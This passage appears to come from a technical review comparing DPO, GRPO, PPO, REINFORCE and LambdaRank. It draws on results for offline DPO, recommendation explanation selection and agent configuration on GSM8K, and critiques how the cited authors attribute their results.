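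DPO can train on answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model. With that copy refreshed every 100 updates, DPO scored 58.9 on MATH-500, matching the fully online version. This makes generation easier to run in parallel, which is a practical advantage unrelated to gradient variance.

### Choosing from a labelled pool

Pairwise training clearly outperformed single-action RL in a recommendation task where the models generated no new text. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani (2026), in *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, prepared 40 explanations for each recommended business and trained small models to pick the best. Each explanation's label was its similarity to a reference text, with 1 being a perfect match. The test set had 2,958 cases, and the results for the neural networks are averages over five runs.

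| Selector | Google Local | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.458 | 0.282 |
| GRPO | 0.470 | 0.283 |
| DPO | 0.475 | 0.294 |
| Network trained to copy LambdaRank | 0.482 | 0.289 |
| LambdaRank | 0.500 | 0.329 |

LambdaRank learns from pairwise comparisons and gives more weight to those that matter most for the ranking. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani attribute its success to dense labels, not lower variance. LambdaRank learns from all 40 labels in a group, whereas PPO and GRPO use the score of one sampled explanation per update. GRPO uses the other labels only to normalise that score.

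The compared selectors also differ in model type. LambdaRank is an ensemble of decision trees with 30 input features, while the others are neural networks with about a million parameters and thousands of inputs. When the same kind of network was trained to copy LambdaRank's rankings, it closed only about 40% of the gap between GRPO and LambdaRank on Google Local. The trees probably account for some of the remainder, although Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani attribute that remainder to information lost in copying.

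The comparison between DPO and GRPO is closer, since both train the same network. DPO was ahead by 0.005 on Google Local and 0.011 on MovieLens, several times the variation between runs. But DPO drew up to 80 pairs for each case, left out pairs with small differences, and weighted the rest by the size of the difference. It had far more label information than GRPO, and its loss restored much of the information about the size of differences that a standard pairwise loss discards.

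REINFORCE didn't need to sample here. With 40 labelled candidates, summing probability × reward × score over the whole pool gives the exact gradient of the expected reward for each case. That exact gradient would be the fair comparison for a method that uses every label. GRPO's baseline, the average label in the pool, was also a poor fit late in training. Once the network mostly picked good explanations, nearly every pick had a label above that average and so received a positive advantage.

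### Configuring agents

Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) report the opposite result in *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*. They kept the language model fixed and trained a small controller to choose the sequence of calls, the tools allowed, the number of tokens to use and the instructions for each question. On GSM8K, the controller reached 85.7% with PPO, 81.2% with GRPO and 79.8% with DPO, and DPO needed three times as many runs of the system to collect its pairs.

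If a pair must contain a successful and a failed attempt at the same question, an 80% success rate makes 68% of random pairs unusable. PPO can learn from every attempt, and from small differences in cost between two correct ones.

Taparia and colleagues attribute DPO's unstable training to noisy labels on configurations with similar rewards. But under their listed settings, each pair should combine a correct attempt with a reward of at least 4 and an incorrect one with a reward of at most 2, which would exclude near ties. Either some training runs didn't use these thresholds or the instability had another cause.

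The gap between DPO and GRPO is also small. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, a difference of 1.4 points is about one standard error. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the result is stronger evidence about the resources needed to collect pairs than about the quality of the gradient.

The paper's main results, from a separate comparison, are less favourable to PPO. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the language model, PPO scored 87.6% and GRPO 82.3%, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GRPO scored 88.9% and PPO 85.5%. DPO was used in this comparison only as a refinement after PPO, and it lowered accuracy to 85.7% with Qwen and 80.1% with Gemini. Training on the controller's own most successful attempts instead raised accuracy to 88.6% and 88.5%, respectively.
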